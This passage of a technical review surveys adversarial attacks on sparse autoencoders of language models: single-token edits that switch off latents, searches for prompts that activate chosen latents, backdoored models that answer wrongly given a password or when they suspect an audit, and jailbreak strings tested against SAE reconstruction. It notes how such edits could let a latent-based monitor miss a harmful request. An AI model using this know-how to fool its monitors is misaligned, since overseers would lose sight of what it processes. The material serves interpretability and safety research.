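In the untargeted attacks, overlap with the original text falls from 100 per cent to roughly 20 to 30 per cent, which is no higher than the overlap between unrelated sentences. One AdvBench prompt asks for a threatening letter to a minority group. Adding "MyBatis", the name of a Java database library, to the end of the prompt reduces the overlap to 20.2 per cent. In a line from a film review, "blanchett's performance confirms her power once again", replacing the last word with "adaptiveStyles", a piece of code, reduces it to 18.3 per cent.

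The targeted attacks nearly double the overlap with the unrelated text. Replacing "commit" with "Ethereum" in a request for a tutorial on how to commit insider trading raises its overlap with a question about analog watches from 28.7 to 57.9 per cent. In the earlier version of the study, replacing a token raised overlap by only 25 to 32 per cent of its starting value, for example from 30 per cent to about 40. Adding tokens at the end, sometimes three instead of one, raised it by 56 to 75 per cent. Li and colleagues think later tokens have more influence on the activation they measure. The untargeted effect is better established because it was about the same size in both versions.

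When they targeted single latents, Li and colleagues could manipulate more than 60 per cent of those they selected, and about 90 per cent when the aim was to switch a latent off. These rates depend heavily on which latents they selected, as the earlier version shows for Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on two datasets:

| Latents attacked | Aim | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest values on the original text | Switch on | 0% |
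| Highest values on the original text | Switch off | 23–34% |
| Off on the original text, strong on the unrelated text | Switch on | 56–64% |
| On for the original text, weak on the unrelated text | Switch off | 82–95% |

The high rates come from latents that behave differently on the two texts, so for each latent, at least one text is already known to produce the desired state. The strongest latents on the original text survived about seven attacks in ten. Li and colleagues suggest that some of them are active on almost every input. This is plausible because every prompt has the same ending, and latents that respond to the words "is about" would probably stay active.

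No attack activated any of the latents with the lowest values. Li and colleagues attribute this to dead latents, which never activate on any text and which Gao and colleagues also found in their SAEs. But some of these latents may work and represent something very unlike the sentence. Resistance to attack counts in the SAE's favour only if the latent works, since a dead latent is useless. Running the SAE over a large corpus would show whether these latents ever activate.

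Li and colleagues also attacked two latents that looked especially interpretable on Neuronpedia, a website that shows the texts on which each latent fires. For these, they left out the extra ending and read the SAE at the word where the latent normally fired. One latent, in layer 29 of Gemma 2 9B, fires on words such as "hurled", "fled" and "fell". Their test sentence is about a man who was "stabbed several times" but got hold of a radio and "hurled" it at a post. Replacing "several" with "Mesozoic" switches the latent off at "hurled".

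This is one of the study's clearest examples of a misleading latent, if the latent really represents such verbs. Its description comes from the texts that activate it most, and a latent for violent events in news reports could have the same top examples. Such a latent might reasonably not activate on a sentence about somebody stabbed "Mesozoic times".

### Other layers and other models

The attacks worked at every depth Li and colleagues tried in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, so using an SAE at a different layer does not prevent them. Targeted attacks were less effective in deeper layers, while untargeted attacks were more effective.

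Texts optimised against one model also changed the latents of the other. Li and colleagues could test this only for concept overlap, because a latent in one model's SAE has no counterpart in the other's. In the earlier version, transfer reduced the change in overlap by up to 25 percentage points for targeted attacks and up to 44 points for untargeted ones.

The effect partly transfers between the two SAEs, which have different dictionaries and reconstruct activations from different base models. A token that disturbs both probably changes how language models in general process the sentence, so the part of the effect that transfers is unlikely to come from a quirk in one SAE's encoder. The part that does not transfer could come from the SAE or from the base model.

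### Probes, summaries and synonyms

Li and colleagues say that the attacks manipulate the latents without notably affecting the base model's activations. They support this with linear probes, which classify an activation by comparing a weighted sum of its coordinates with a threshold. The probes detect each dataset's main concept, and their false negative rate rose by only 0 to 4.5 percentage points after the attacks.

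This result is useful for monitoring because a simple classifier can still find the main concept in the activation after most of the top latents have changed. However, the comparison favours the probes, because the search optimised its tokens only against the latents. A search designed to lower a probe's output might find a token that makes the probe miss the concept too.

The probe result is weak evidence that the activation stayed the same, because a probe's output depends only on the activation's position along one direction. Gemma 2 9B's activations have 3,584 coordinates, so the activation could move any distance in the other 3,583 independent directions without changing the output.

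The earlier version has a test that covers more of the model's behaviour. Li and colleagues let the base models complete the words "The previous sentence is about" before and after an attack, and asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini whether the completions had the same main topic. It found no significant difference after 93 to 100 per cent of the attacks, depending on the model, dataset and kind of edit, so the attacks seldom change the topic that the model would name. The test would miss smaller changes, because an activation can encode the presence of a stray piece of code and still lead to the right topic.

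As another control, replacing one word with a synonym leaves an overlap of 66 to 73 per cent in the top latents and does not switch any of the selected latents. The attacks therefore do much more than an ordinary change of word. But a synonym still displaces between a third and a half as many top latents as an attack does, so some of an attack's effect presumably comes from changing any word at all.

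Unlike the attack tokens, the synonyms fit the sentence and were not chosen by a search. Testing random words that do not fit would separate these two effects. If random words also lowered the overlap to 30 per cent, the search would have contributed little, since any word that does not fit would change the latents as much. If the overlap stayed near 70 per cent, the search would have found tokens that are unusually effective at changing the latents.

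### How much the latents change on ordinary text

Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the effect of unoptimised changes to prompts. They used 27 SAEs from eight language models and 1,000 short prompts. In each prompt they kept one phrase fixed, altered the text around it, and compared the latents active on the phrase's last token before and after. Some alterations used irrelevant sentences, such as "The office window was closed before lunch", and others substituted words, such as one person's name for another.

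| Change to the text | Original latents that remain | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| One word substituted | 87% | Mei and Ma |
| Punctuation added | 81% | Mei and Ma |
| One synonym | 66–73% | Li and colleagues |
| Irrelevant sentence in front | 53% | Mei and Ma |
| One optimised token | 20–30% | Li and colleagues |

The two studies used different prompts and mostly different SAEs. Li and colleagues count the top $k$ latents, while Mei and Ma count every active one. Mei and Ma also report Jaccard overlap, which is the number of latents active on both texts divided by the number active on either. It gives lower figures than concept overlap, and is 0.383 for the irrelevant sentence. For two sets of equal size, a concept overlap of $O$ corresponds to a Jaccard overlap of $O/(2-O)$, so the attacks' 20 to 30 per cent would be about 0.11 to 0.18.

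Allowing for those differences, the attacks clearly change more latents than ordinary variation does, but the gap is smaller than a comparison with 100 per cent suggests. One optimised token displaces 70 to 80 per cent of the latents, and one irrelevant sentence displaces 47 per cent. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) found in *Beyond a Bag of Features* that even adding compatible adjectives to a noun typically switches off 20 to 60 per cent of the latents active on the noun.

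Much of this turnover probably starts in the base model. When Mei and Ma blocked later tokens in Pythia from attending to the irrelevant sentence, the latents' response fell to 5.5 per cent of its original size. The phrase was the same in both texts, but its activation also contained information about what came before it. An SAE that reconstructs the activation well has to represent that information too.

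### How far the activation must have moved

An SAE produces the same latents whenever it receives the same activation, so the attacks must have changed the activation at least a little. The encoder gives a lower limit on how much. Let $e_j$ be latent $j$'s encoder row, $z_j$ its pre-activation and $\theta_j$ its threshold. If an edit moves the activation by $\delta$, the pre-activation changes by $e_j \cdot \delta$. Switching off a JumpReLU latent therefore requires

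$$\|\delta\|_2 \;\ge\; \frac{z_j - \theta_j}{\|e_j\|_2}$$

The same reasoning applies to a TopK SAE, except that the other latents' values set the threshold and also change with the edit.

Overlap can therefore be low because the activation moved a long way, or because many of the top latents were so close to the cutoff that a small movement pushed them below it. In the four-latent example, small changes in two values halved the overlap because the values were close together. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, a 2026 study of TopK SAEs, offers some support for the second explanation. It found that the latents lost after a paraphrase tend to be near the cutoff.

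Closeness to the cutoff does not explain the most extreme examples, however. In the AdvBench prompt "Provide instructions on how to steal from a store without getting caught", replacing "caught" with a percent sign and a closing bracket moves one latent from 5th place to 53,728th. The activation must have moved a good deal along that latent's encoder direction, but this movement could still be small compared with the activation's length. Comparing the distance between the activations before and after each attack with the distance between the activations of unrelated texts would show whether it was.

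In some of the examples, the new token changes the meaning of the text, so it makes sense that the base model's activation changes too. Replacing "sales" with "defenses" in "Federated sales decline in August", a headline about a department-store company, raises the headline's overlap with one about the runner Hicham El Guerrouj from 27.1 to 61.3 per cent. "Defenses" is a common word in sports reports, and the altered headline could well be about sport. In "Office Depot Sees Profit Below Views", replacing "Depot" with "UITableView", a component of iPhone apps, removes the company's name and gives "Views" a second meaning.

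Other examples are harder to explain in this way. Adding "MyBatis" to the end of the request for a threatening letter doesn't change what is requested. Still, many of the successful tokens come from program code, and a model trained on a lot of code may process such a token as a sign that the text comes from a source file or a badly copied web page. In that case, code latents should activate. The labels of the newly active latents would help to settle this, because code latents are accurate for a sentence that contains code, while latents about watches are misleading for a request about insider trading.

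A monitoring system could fail in either case. Suppose it raises an alarm when a latent for theft is active, and the stray bracket switches that latent off. The system would then miss the request for help with stealing, even if the SAE reconstructed the new activation perfectly.

### The missing reconstruction error

Li and colleagues do not seem to have measured reconstruction error, either in their main experiments or in the appendices. Concept overlap is no substitute for it. In the SAE with 360 latents around the circle, one per degree, only one latent may be active. Turning the input from 10 to 11 degrees replaces the active latent, so the overlap drops from 1 to 0, but the error is zero at both angles and the reconstruction turns by only one degree. In the SAE with three latents, turning the input from 59 to 61 degrees also drops the overlap to 0, but the SAE loses almost three quarters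 of the squared length at both angles and the reconstruction turns by 120 degrees.

The error can also grow while the overlap stays at 1. This can happen when a token moves the activation in a direction orthogonal to the active latents' encoder rows and no other latent switches on. An attack that scores texts by overlap would discard such a token, even if it produced the worst reconstruction in the search.

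The attacks' implications for the SAE therefore depend on the error after the attack and the distance the activation moved, neither of which the study reports. If the error stayed low and the activation moved far, the new latents describe a real change in the base model. If the error stayed low but the activation hardly moved, the dictionary can describe almost the same activation with quite different sets of latents, and it would be a mistake to treat any one set as the list of concepts in the text. If the error rose sharply, some of these one-token edits also lead to reconstruction blind spots.

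Both numbers take little extra computation. The search already computes the activation and the latents for every text it scores, so the error takes only one more multiplication, by the decoder matrix. It would make sense to measure the error at the inserted token as well as at the end of the prompt. Ordinary text probably contains few business headlines with "UITableView" in the middle, so an SAE trained on it could have a large error at that token even if it reconstructs the activation at the final token well.

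## Writing prompts that activate a chosen latent

Li and colleagues started from a sentence and measured how far one token could change its latents. Other researchers start from a latent and search for text that activates it as strongly as possible, usually to learn what it represents. These searches also test the latent's label. If a prompt activates the latent strongly without containing the labelled concept, the label is wrong or incomplete. Several of these studies also measure how natural the text is, which shows how much lower a search scores when its text must stay close to ordinary language.

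### Evolutionary prompt optimisation

Thompson and colleagues call their extended version of GCG evolutionary prompt optimisation (EPO). It penalises improbable text to keep prompts readable. For a prompt $t$ of $n$ tokens, EPO maximises

$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \lambda\,C(t), \qquad C(t) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i \mid t_{<i})$$

Here $f(t)$ is the activation of the chosen neuron or latent, and $C(t)$ is the prompt's average cross-entropy under a language model, which is low for fluent text. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much fluency counts relative to activation.

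The best weight differs from one neuron to another, so EPO uses several at once. Thompson and colleagues kept eight prompts of 12 tokens each, with weights from 0.1 to 10. In every round, EPO makes 32 variants of each prompt by the GCG step, then picks the best of all 256 variants for each weight. A variant of a very fluent prompt can therefore replace a less fluent one. After 300 rounds, or about 200 seconds on one graphics card, EPO has scored 76,800 prompts. It returns a frontier, meaning the prompts for which it found no alternative that was both more fluent and more activating. These are some of the frontier prompts for a neuron in layer 17 of Pythia-12B:

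| Prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| STV is the best format on TV, the radio and | 0.13 | 3.4 |
| Quest™ is the newest hit on TV, streaming online or | 2.55 | 4.0 |
| Theater® is the interactive hit on TV, streaming online or | 3.03 | 4.5 |
| Museum™ is the interactive hit on TV, streaming online or | 3.18 | 5.0 |
| UCLA section, The CW incarnate ABC form currently 24 USA | 3.54 | 8.2 |

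Prompts can reach most of the activation with little loss of fluency. The last prompt activates the neuron only 11 per cent more than the one above it, but its tokens are on average about 24 times less probable.

Extracts of 12 tokens from the Pile, Pythia's training data, have a mean cross-entropy of 3.7 and a standard deviation of 1.1. Thompson and colleagues therefore treat prompts with a cross-entropy below 6 as within the range of ordinary text.

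Whether EPO finds higher scores than a corpus search can depend on the limit on cross-entropy. Thompson and colleagues picked 50 random directions in each of seven layers and looked for text whose activation lay as far as possible along each one. EPO did better than a scan of 100 million tokens of the Pile when cross-entropy was unlimited, but the scan did slightly better when the limit was 6. For the neuron that responds to phrases like "for example", however, EPO's prompts at a cross-entropy of about 4 produced activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than the best examples from 500 million tokens, though this took 60 runs.

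In 2024 researchers also applied EPO to SAE latents in two small models, OpenAI's GPT-2 Small and Google's Gemma 1 2B. Some of the prompts EPO produced for GPT-2 Small activated their latents more strongly than any prompt in a sample of 24,576, each 128 tokens long. For one of these latents, which seemed to represent legalisation, the first attempt produced such a prompt, and it was mostly readable. The sample has only about three million tokens, though, so a larger one might have contained stronger examples.

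On Gemma, most prompts resembled texts already known to activate the latent, but for a latent that had seemed to represent prohibitions, the prompts were mainly about meetings. Cardoso and colleagues call the prompts from this work moderately interpretable. Some of the prompts' odd features came from how they were scored. The Gemma search measured how far the activation lay along the latent's decoder direction, without using the encoder, so a high score did not guarantee that the latent was active. The fluency penalty also favoured openings such as "increa" and "maneu", because Gemma assigned these fragments a high probability at the very start of a text.

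### ContextBench

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for this kind of search. It includes 205 latents from SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, chosen to vary in how often they fire, how many different words activate them, and whether they respond to a single token or a whole passage. It excludes latents that fire on more than 2 per cent of tokens or on fewer than one in 100,000.

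A prompt's score is the latent's highest value on any of its tokens, divided by the highest value among known examples from a corpus. A score above 1 means the prompt activates the latent more strongly than any known example. Only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9 count, since very low values often come from repeating one word. To test whether cross-entropy measures fluency, five people were asked to rate 80 sentences from another of the benchmark's tasks, and sentences with lower cross-entropy tended to get higher ratings (rank correlation 0.94). The upper limit is generous enough that the "UCLA section" prompt would pass, although different language models give somewhat different values.

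Graham and colleagues also extended EPO in two ways, because changing one token at a time can fail when a better prompt differs in several places. Every 50 rounds, EPO-Assist gives OpenAI's GPT-4o the current prompts and their scores, then adds the new prompts GPT-4o writes to the search. EPO-Inpainting uses LLaDA, a language model that fills gaps using the text on both sides. Every 15 rounds, the method keeps the quarter of the tokens where the latent is most active, keeps each remaining token with a probability of one in four, and has LLaDA rewrite the rest. On average, this replaces a little over half of the prompt.

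The detailed results cover 102 latents from Gemma 2 2B. As a baseline, GPT-4o wrote prompts for each latent after seeing its label and top corpus examples.

| Method | Mean score | Latents on which it beats the corpus examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 0.45 | 17% |
| GCG | 2.11 | 69% |
| EPO | 3.11 | 95% |
| EPO-Assist | 3.56 | 95% |
| EPO-Inpainting | 3.79 | 97% |

The mean scores may be unreliable. Scores are scaled by the corpus maximum, so no corpus example should score above 1, but one scores 35. For at least some latents, the maximum used for scaling must differ from the values that Graham and colleagues measured themselves. The win rates are more reliable because a wrong scale affects both prompts in a comparison equally.

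The extensions improve on EPO only modestly. EPO-Inpainting beat plain EPO on 60 per cent of latents and lost on 37 per cent, while EPO-Assist beat it on 57 per cent and lost on 38 per cent. The choice of target matters more. When Graham and colleagues optimised and scored the latent's average value over the whole prompt, EPO-Inpainting beat the corpus examples on only half of the latents. Producing one token with an extreme value is evidently much easier than producing a passage on which the latent stays unusually active.

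### Why searches stall

Searches that change one token at a time often get stuck. Thompson and colleagues give the example of an important word made of two tokens. Replacing only one of them produces a non-word, which lowers fluency and may not raise the activation, so the search rejects the change even when replacing both would improve the prompt.

Graham and colleagues found an extreme case of this in models they had trained to answer questions wrongly whenever the prompt contained a password. When EPO searched for text that made wrong answers more likely, it found the password "flower" in 5 per cent of attempts, but it never found "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower". Part of a password has no effect on the answers, so the score does not rise as the search gets closer to the full password. EPO also failed with the same kind of score on another model, which answered wrongly when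 the prompt suggested it was being audited. It succeeded almost every time when Graham and colleagues instead used the direction of a probe they had trained to detect the trigger.

Cardoso and colleagues designed ADAPT to avoid such dead ends when the target is an SAE latent. They had found that GCG reached a higher final activation in 62 per cent of comparisons when it started from text generated by the base model rather than from random tokens. ADAPT therefore builds its starting prompts by beam search, which extends many prompts at once and keeps only the best at each step. It begins with single tokens and adds others that are likely under the base model. It inserts tokens in the middle as well as at the end, because the score is the latent's value on the last token. If tokens were added only at the end, the search for a latent that represents the word "foo" would produce "foo foo foo",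 even if a single "foo" in a better context would activate the latent more.

In the main phase, each round draws its replacement tokens either from GCG's gradient shortlist or from the base model's own predictions, with equal probability. The predictions need no backward pass, so ADAPT can work on 20 prompts in those rounds instead of 10. It divides the prompts into three groups and reserves places for each group, so that near-copies of one successful prompt cannot take over. The fluency penalty starts low and grows, with a weight in round $t$ of

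$$\lambda_t = \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{1 + e^{-s(t - t_{\text{mid}})}}$$

Here $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the round in which the weight grows fastest, and $s$ controls how sudden the growth is.

Cardoso and colleagues compared four methods, ADAPT, GCG, EPO and BEAST, on 486 latents from six layers of Gemma 2 2B. BEAST is a beam search that uses no gradients. They measured each prompt's activation relative to the latent's best example on Neuronpedia, and where the prompt would rank among the latent's top 15 examples. ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70 per cent of latents, EPO on 79 per cent and BEAST on 84 per cent. GCG did better than BEAST in early layers and slightly worse in the last ones, which suggests the two methods fail on different latents.

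GCG beat EPO on 63 per cent of latents in this comparison, whereas EPO beat GCG on 92 per cent in ContextBench. The number of attempts probably explains the difference. Graham and colleagues ran GCG with one prompt at a time, while Cardoso and colleagues ran it on six separate prompts and kept the best result. EPO also maintained six prompts, but they tended to become variations of one another. The fluency filter in ContextBench does not explain the difference, because EPO's mean score was still higher than GCG's without it, at 3.33 against 2.18.

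### What an unusually strong prompt reveals

A prompt that activates a latent more strongly than any dataset example may show more accurately what concept the latent represents. One latent in ContextBench seemed to represent recent celebrities, since its top corpus examples were mostly about them. EPO and its extensions produced prompts about famous people from the past that activated it more strongly. The corpus examples had apparently made the concept look narrower than it is.

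In other cases the label is wrong. GPT-4o used Neuronpedia's description of another latent to write prompts, but they barely activated it. Prompts from the EPO methods showed that it fires mostly on the number "1". Somebody who relied on the label while using this latent to monitor text would have misunderstood what it was detecting, even if the SAE reconstructed every activation well.

A prompt that strongly activates a latent may also be unlike any text the model meets in use. In the GPT-2 study, a search activated the legalisation latent and a Wonder Woman latent on the same token, but only when the fluency penalty was very weak. A latent's value can also grow because the whole activation vector gets longer, so a high value may not reflect a stronger or clearer concept. None of these studies seems to report that length. Saini, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability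 and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, avoid this problem by dividing their score by the vector's length.

The strongest prompts can also mislead readers about what a neuron or latent does at ordinary values. Thompson and colleagues found that many unrelated prompts could activate their "for example" neuron up to a value of about 5. Above 5, it responded almost exclusively to phrases about examples. A label based on the strongest prompts would be accurate for those high values but wrong for much of the text that activates the neuron.

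To tell these cases apart, a researcher can form a hypothesis from the optimised prompt about what activates the latent, then test it with ordinary sentences. If plain sentences about long-dead film stars activate the celebrity latent, the old label was too narrow. If only the optimised prompt activates it, the result is little evidence of how the latent behaves on ordinary text.

Cardoso and colleagues found little evidence that a fluency requirement makes the prompts more informative. They added fluency penalties of four sizes to GCG on 50 difficult latents, and larger penalties lowered the activation without helping the search escape dead ends. Three raters, one of them an author, then rated from 1 to 5 how clearly prompts for 60 latents showed the concept. A moderate penalty made no significant difference to the ratings of GCG's prompts. Prompts that activated a latent more strongly than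 its top dataset example were nearly always interpretable, with or without a penalty.

That result makes sense if the aim is to recognise a concept. ADAPT's prompt "times aanki Stark magnet first unveiled as the" activates both a latent for Marvel films and a latent for magnets, and a reader can see why even though it isn't a sentence. But nobody would type it, so it is poor evidence of how the SAE behaves in use. A researcher who wants to know whether a misleading latent matters in practice needs fluent prompts.

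EPO can produce more readable prompts when it starts from a sentence instead of random tokens. Saini and colleagues used it to find short prompts that reduce unwanted behaviour, such as agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion. From random tokens, it mostly produced fragments. When they started it from "Let's think critically and disagree if necessary", it produced "think twice and ask if necessary. Yet", which lowered the error rate from 69 to 56 per cent. The new prompt is still slightly broken, but much closer to something a person might write.

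### Differences inside the base model

A prompt can look natural, or produce natural output, and still give the base model unusual activations. Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) found in *Unnatural language processing* that machine-generated prompts produce different attention patterns and activate different units than human ones, even when the model's output is similar.

*Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* compared natural and optimised prompts on 17 open models of up to three billion parameters. For each natural prompt, GCG searched for another that made the model likely to continue in the same way. Classifiers could tell the two kinds apart by their activations, but the same classifiers did little better than chance at telling natural prompts from randomly generated ones. This result is surprising, but if it holds up, the classifiers were not just detecting gibberish.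 They may have detected rare tokens, which were more common in the optimised prompts than in the natural ones.

The difference does not seem confined to one part of the activation. Setting the most distinctive coordinates to zero changed the model's predictions about as much for natural prompts as for optimised ones in most layers. George Washington University's summary of this research, *Intriguing properties of language models*, therefore rejects the idea that a dedicated subspace explains how optimised prompts work. In instruction-tuned models, predictions for the two kinds of prompt were similar in early layers, diverged in the middle layers and converged again near the end. An SAE on a middle layer may therefore receive quite different activations from two prompts that produce almost the same output.

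The study of 17 models used prompts optimised with GCG without a fluency penalty, so its results may not apply to EPO's more fluent prompts. Saini and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about EPO. Their models normally had about 50 active latents per token. This rose to between 50 and 60 when they used EPO to optimise prompts against a direction built from 20 SAE latents, and to more than 150 when they added a vector directly to the activation. They conclude that the EPO prompts preserve the model's natural activation structure. The latent counts are weak evidence for this without the reconstruction error, because an SAE can have a normal number of active latents and still fail to reconstruct much of the activation, or activate the wrong latents.

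### A frontier for reconstruction error

EPO works with any score that has a gradient with respect to the input tokens, so a researcher could use it to search for reconstruction errors, although no published study seems to have tried this. *TROPT* (2026), a framework for this kind of text search, describes such methods as flexible across objectives and models. The closest precedent for the objective is in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which describes a search for the masks on a model's components, rather than the text, that maximise reconstruction loss. Random sampling greatly underestimated the worst-case loss there.

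With the normalised error $s$ from the earlier GCG procedure, the objective could be

$$L_\lambda(t) = 10\,s\big(x(t)\big) - \lambda\,C(t)$$

The factor of 10 puts the two terms on a similar scale. Suppose a change of wording doubles $s$ from 0.3 to 0.6 but raises the cross-entropy from 4 to 8. Without the factor, the change adds 0.3 to the objective but subtracts at least 0.4, even at EPO's lowest weight of 0.1, so EPO would reject it at every weight and never explore the less fluent part of the frontier. With the factor, EPO accepts the change only at weights below 0.75.

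The average cross-entropy can hide a single very unlikely token. If 11 tokens have a negative log-probability of 3.5 each and the twelfth has 15, the average is only 4.5, well within the ordinary range. That one token could cause the whole error. A sensible search would limit the least likely token as well as the average, and report both. If ordinary text precedes the optimised tokens, the cross-entropy should take that text into account.

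The researcher would then plot ordinary passages on the same axes, using tokens at similar positions. If EPO finds larger errors than any in the corpus sample at a cross-entropy of about 4, the SAE reconstructs some plausible text worse than anything in the sample. If EPO finds larger errors only above 8, they come from text that people are unlikely to write. Thompson and colleagues' results for random directions suggest that a large corpus could match EPO on fluent text, so the sample should be as large as possible.

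A third search, using freely adjustable vectors in place of tokens, could show how much the restriction to real tokens matters. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) made this comparison for a different target, the activation that makes a model write German. On Gemma 2 2B, the search with 20 adjustable vectors succeeded in 29 of 30 attempts, and the search over real tokens did less well. If adjustable vectors produced much larger reconstruction errors than EPO, either no text reaches those errors or EPO failed to find it. If they did not, a better search over tokens would be unlikely to find much larger errors.

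## What attacks on the base model do inside the autoencoder

The searches described so far change an input to change an SAE's latents. An attack on the base model instead tries to make the model err, for example by misclassifying an image or complying with a harmful request. The attacker usually ignores the SAE, so these attacks show how it responds to adversarial inputs that weren't designed to disturb it. Some of these inputs activate many more latents than ordinary inputs do, but the studies that measured this do not seem to report the reconstruction error.

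### How weak features add up

One explanation for such attacks is superposition. A feature, in this literature, is a property of the input that the base model represents as a direction in activation space. A model with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to each other, but it can represent many more features if their directions overlap slightly. The cost is interference, because an active feature also shows up faintly along the directions of others. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the reading of feature $j$ as

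$$v_j^{\top} x = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i \,(v_j^{\top} v_i)$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $v_i$ is the unit direction of feature $i$, and $a_i$ is how strongly that feature is present.

Suppose feature $j$ is absent and 50 other features are each present at strength 0.1. Their directions are orthogonal, and each has a cosine of either 0.1 or −0.1 with $v_j$, so each adds or subtracts 0.01 from the signal for feature $j$. On an ordinary input the signs are mixed, and the total is typically about $0.01 \times \sqrt{50} \approx 0.07$. An attacker can choose 50 features whose cosines are all positive, which produces a fairly strong signal of $50 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.5$ even though feature $j$ is absent.

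The same input could make an SAE activate the wrong latent. Suppose the SAE's encoder and decoder use the features' own directions, and each latent has a threshold of 0.3. The latents for the 50 features that are present have pre-activations of 0.1, so they stay off. Only the latent for the absent feature switches on, with a pre-activation of 0.5, so the reconstruction is $0.5 v_j$. The squared error is 0.25, which is half of the activation's squared length of 0.5.

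Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between superposition and attacks in toy models that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then rebuild them. Their attack changes the input by up to 10 per cent of the average input length to maximise the reconstruction error. It therefore searches directly for inputs that an autoencoder reconstructs badly, although an SAE expands its input into more numbers rather than compressing it. Gorton and Lewis varied how rare the features were, because models superpose more features when each one is rarely present. Models with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, except for a dip where features had settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training, which includes attacked inputs in the training data, made the models less vulnerable and led them to superpose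 fewer features.

The missing features may be the ones that attacks disturb most easily. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) gave the same kind of toy model 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Adversarially trained models dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested, while ordinarily trained models kept every feature at two of those levels. But the strong features were 30 times larger, so ignoring the weak ones added little to the error. With a smaller ratio, the split between dropped and kept features might be less exact.

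Stevinson and colleagues predicted the attacks from the overlaps between directions. In small networks, the input change made by a gradient attack had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted best change, compared with zero for random changes. They conclude that superposition is sufficient to make a model vulnerable but not necessary. An attack on a real model may therefore work differently, and the SAE's response may not resemble the calculation above.

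### More active latents

Gorton and Lewis also trained SAEs on ResNet18, an image classifier, and counted the active latents on 100,000 images before and after two kinds of attack. One takes a single gradient step, and the other takes many small steps.

| Part of the network | Ordinary images | One-step attack | Iterative attack | Increase under iterative attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36 | 46 | 40 | 1.1 times |
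| Stage 1 | 33 | 42 | 42 | 1.3 times |
| Stage 2 | 62 | 68 | 76 | 1.2 times |
| Stage 3 | 73 | 75 | 101 | 1.4 times |
| Stage 4 | 126 | 128 | 351 | 2.8 times |

The iterative attack has its largest effect at the last stage, just before the network chooses a class, while the one-step attack has most of its effect early and almost none by the end. Gorton and Lewis suggest that an iterative attack can exploit interference at each layer in turn, so the effects accumulate.

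The counts fit that explanation, but an attack could also raise them by increasing the norm of the activations, which can push more ReLU latents past their fixed biases. Gorton and Lewis standardised the activations using the mean and standard deviation of a subset of the training data, which doesn't remove differences in norm between images. It would help to know the norms of the attacked activations and how many latents activate under random noise of the same size.

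The effect on reconstruction is also uncertain. The extra latents give the SAE more directions, so the error on attacked images might stay low. But if most of these latents are false alarms, as in the calculation with 50 weak features, the error could rise with the count. A TopK SAE would not show this difference in counts, because its count is fixed.

### Models trained to resist attacks

If attacks exploit superposition, models that resist them may be easier for an SAE to reconstruct. Gorton and Lewis compared four versions of ResNet18, one trained normally and three trained against increasingly large attacks. They fitted TopK SAEs with 8, 16 and 32 active latents. At each setting, the more robust models had lower reconstruction error. Gorton and Lewis take this as evidence that the more robust models have less superposition, and write that they have no other hypothesis to explain it.

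Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found a less consistent relationship. They estimate how many features a network uses from each latent's share $p_i$ of the total activation across a dataset:

$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

$F$ is 4 when four latents have equal shares, but only about 1.2 when one has 97 per cent and the other three have 1 per cent each. Adversarial training lowered $F$ when the task was hard or the network was small. It raised $F$ when the task was simple and the network had spare capacity, so a model can become more robust while using more features.

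The closest evidence for language models comes from *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026). Elimadi continued training GPT-2 Small on a billion tokens, once normally and once with attacks that shift the token embeddings, to produce a standard and a robust model. The SAEs had 12,288 latents, with an average of 32 active per token. On ordinary text held out from the training of both the models and the SAEs, the SAEs' mean squared reconstruction error was 1.1601 for the standard model and 1.1293 for the robust one, which is 2.65 per cent lower. The difference is small but consistent, since the ranges from three SAE training runs per model did not overlap. In a normalised activation space, the robust model's error was about 12 per cent lower, though Elimadi reports this for one run per model.

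The models also differed in how many latents were active on a task where they had to name the person who receives something. Both got more than 99 per cent of the answers right, but the robust model had 1,196 different latents active at the relevant positions, 26 per cent fewer than the 1,612 in the standard model.

The small reduction in error came with a large gain in robustness. The attack raised the standard model's loss by 1.64 and the robust model's by 0.36, which is 78 per cent less. Most of the SAE's error on ordinary text therefore seems to have little to do with what makes the model vulnerable. Elimadi did not measure the SAE's error on attacked text, where the two models might differ more.

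Elimadi's results also suggest an alternative to Gorton and Lewis's explanation. Models trained more strongly against attacks had activations that varied more along a few main directions and less along the rest. An SAE can reconstruct such activations more accurately with the same number of latents, even if the model represents as many features as before.

### Replacing activations with reconstructions

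Researchers have also tried using the reconstruction error as a defence. If an attack depends on a part of the activation that the SAE cannot represent, replacing the activation with its reconstruction should remove that part. Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, made this replacement at one layer in each of six language models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. They used GCG to find 20-token strings that made the model comply when added to a harmful request.

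The median attack success rate fell from 55 per cent without the SAE to 19 per cent with it. The paper describes the 19 per cent figure inconsistently, but its results for each model suggest that the figure comes from strings that GCG optimised with the SAE in place. Strings optimised against the original models had a median success rate of about 14 per cent once the SAE was inserted.

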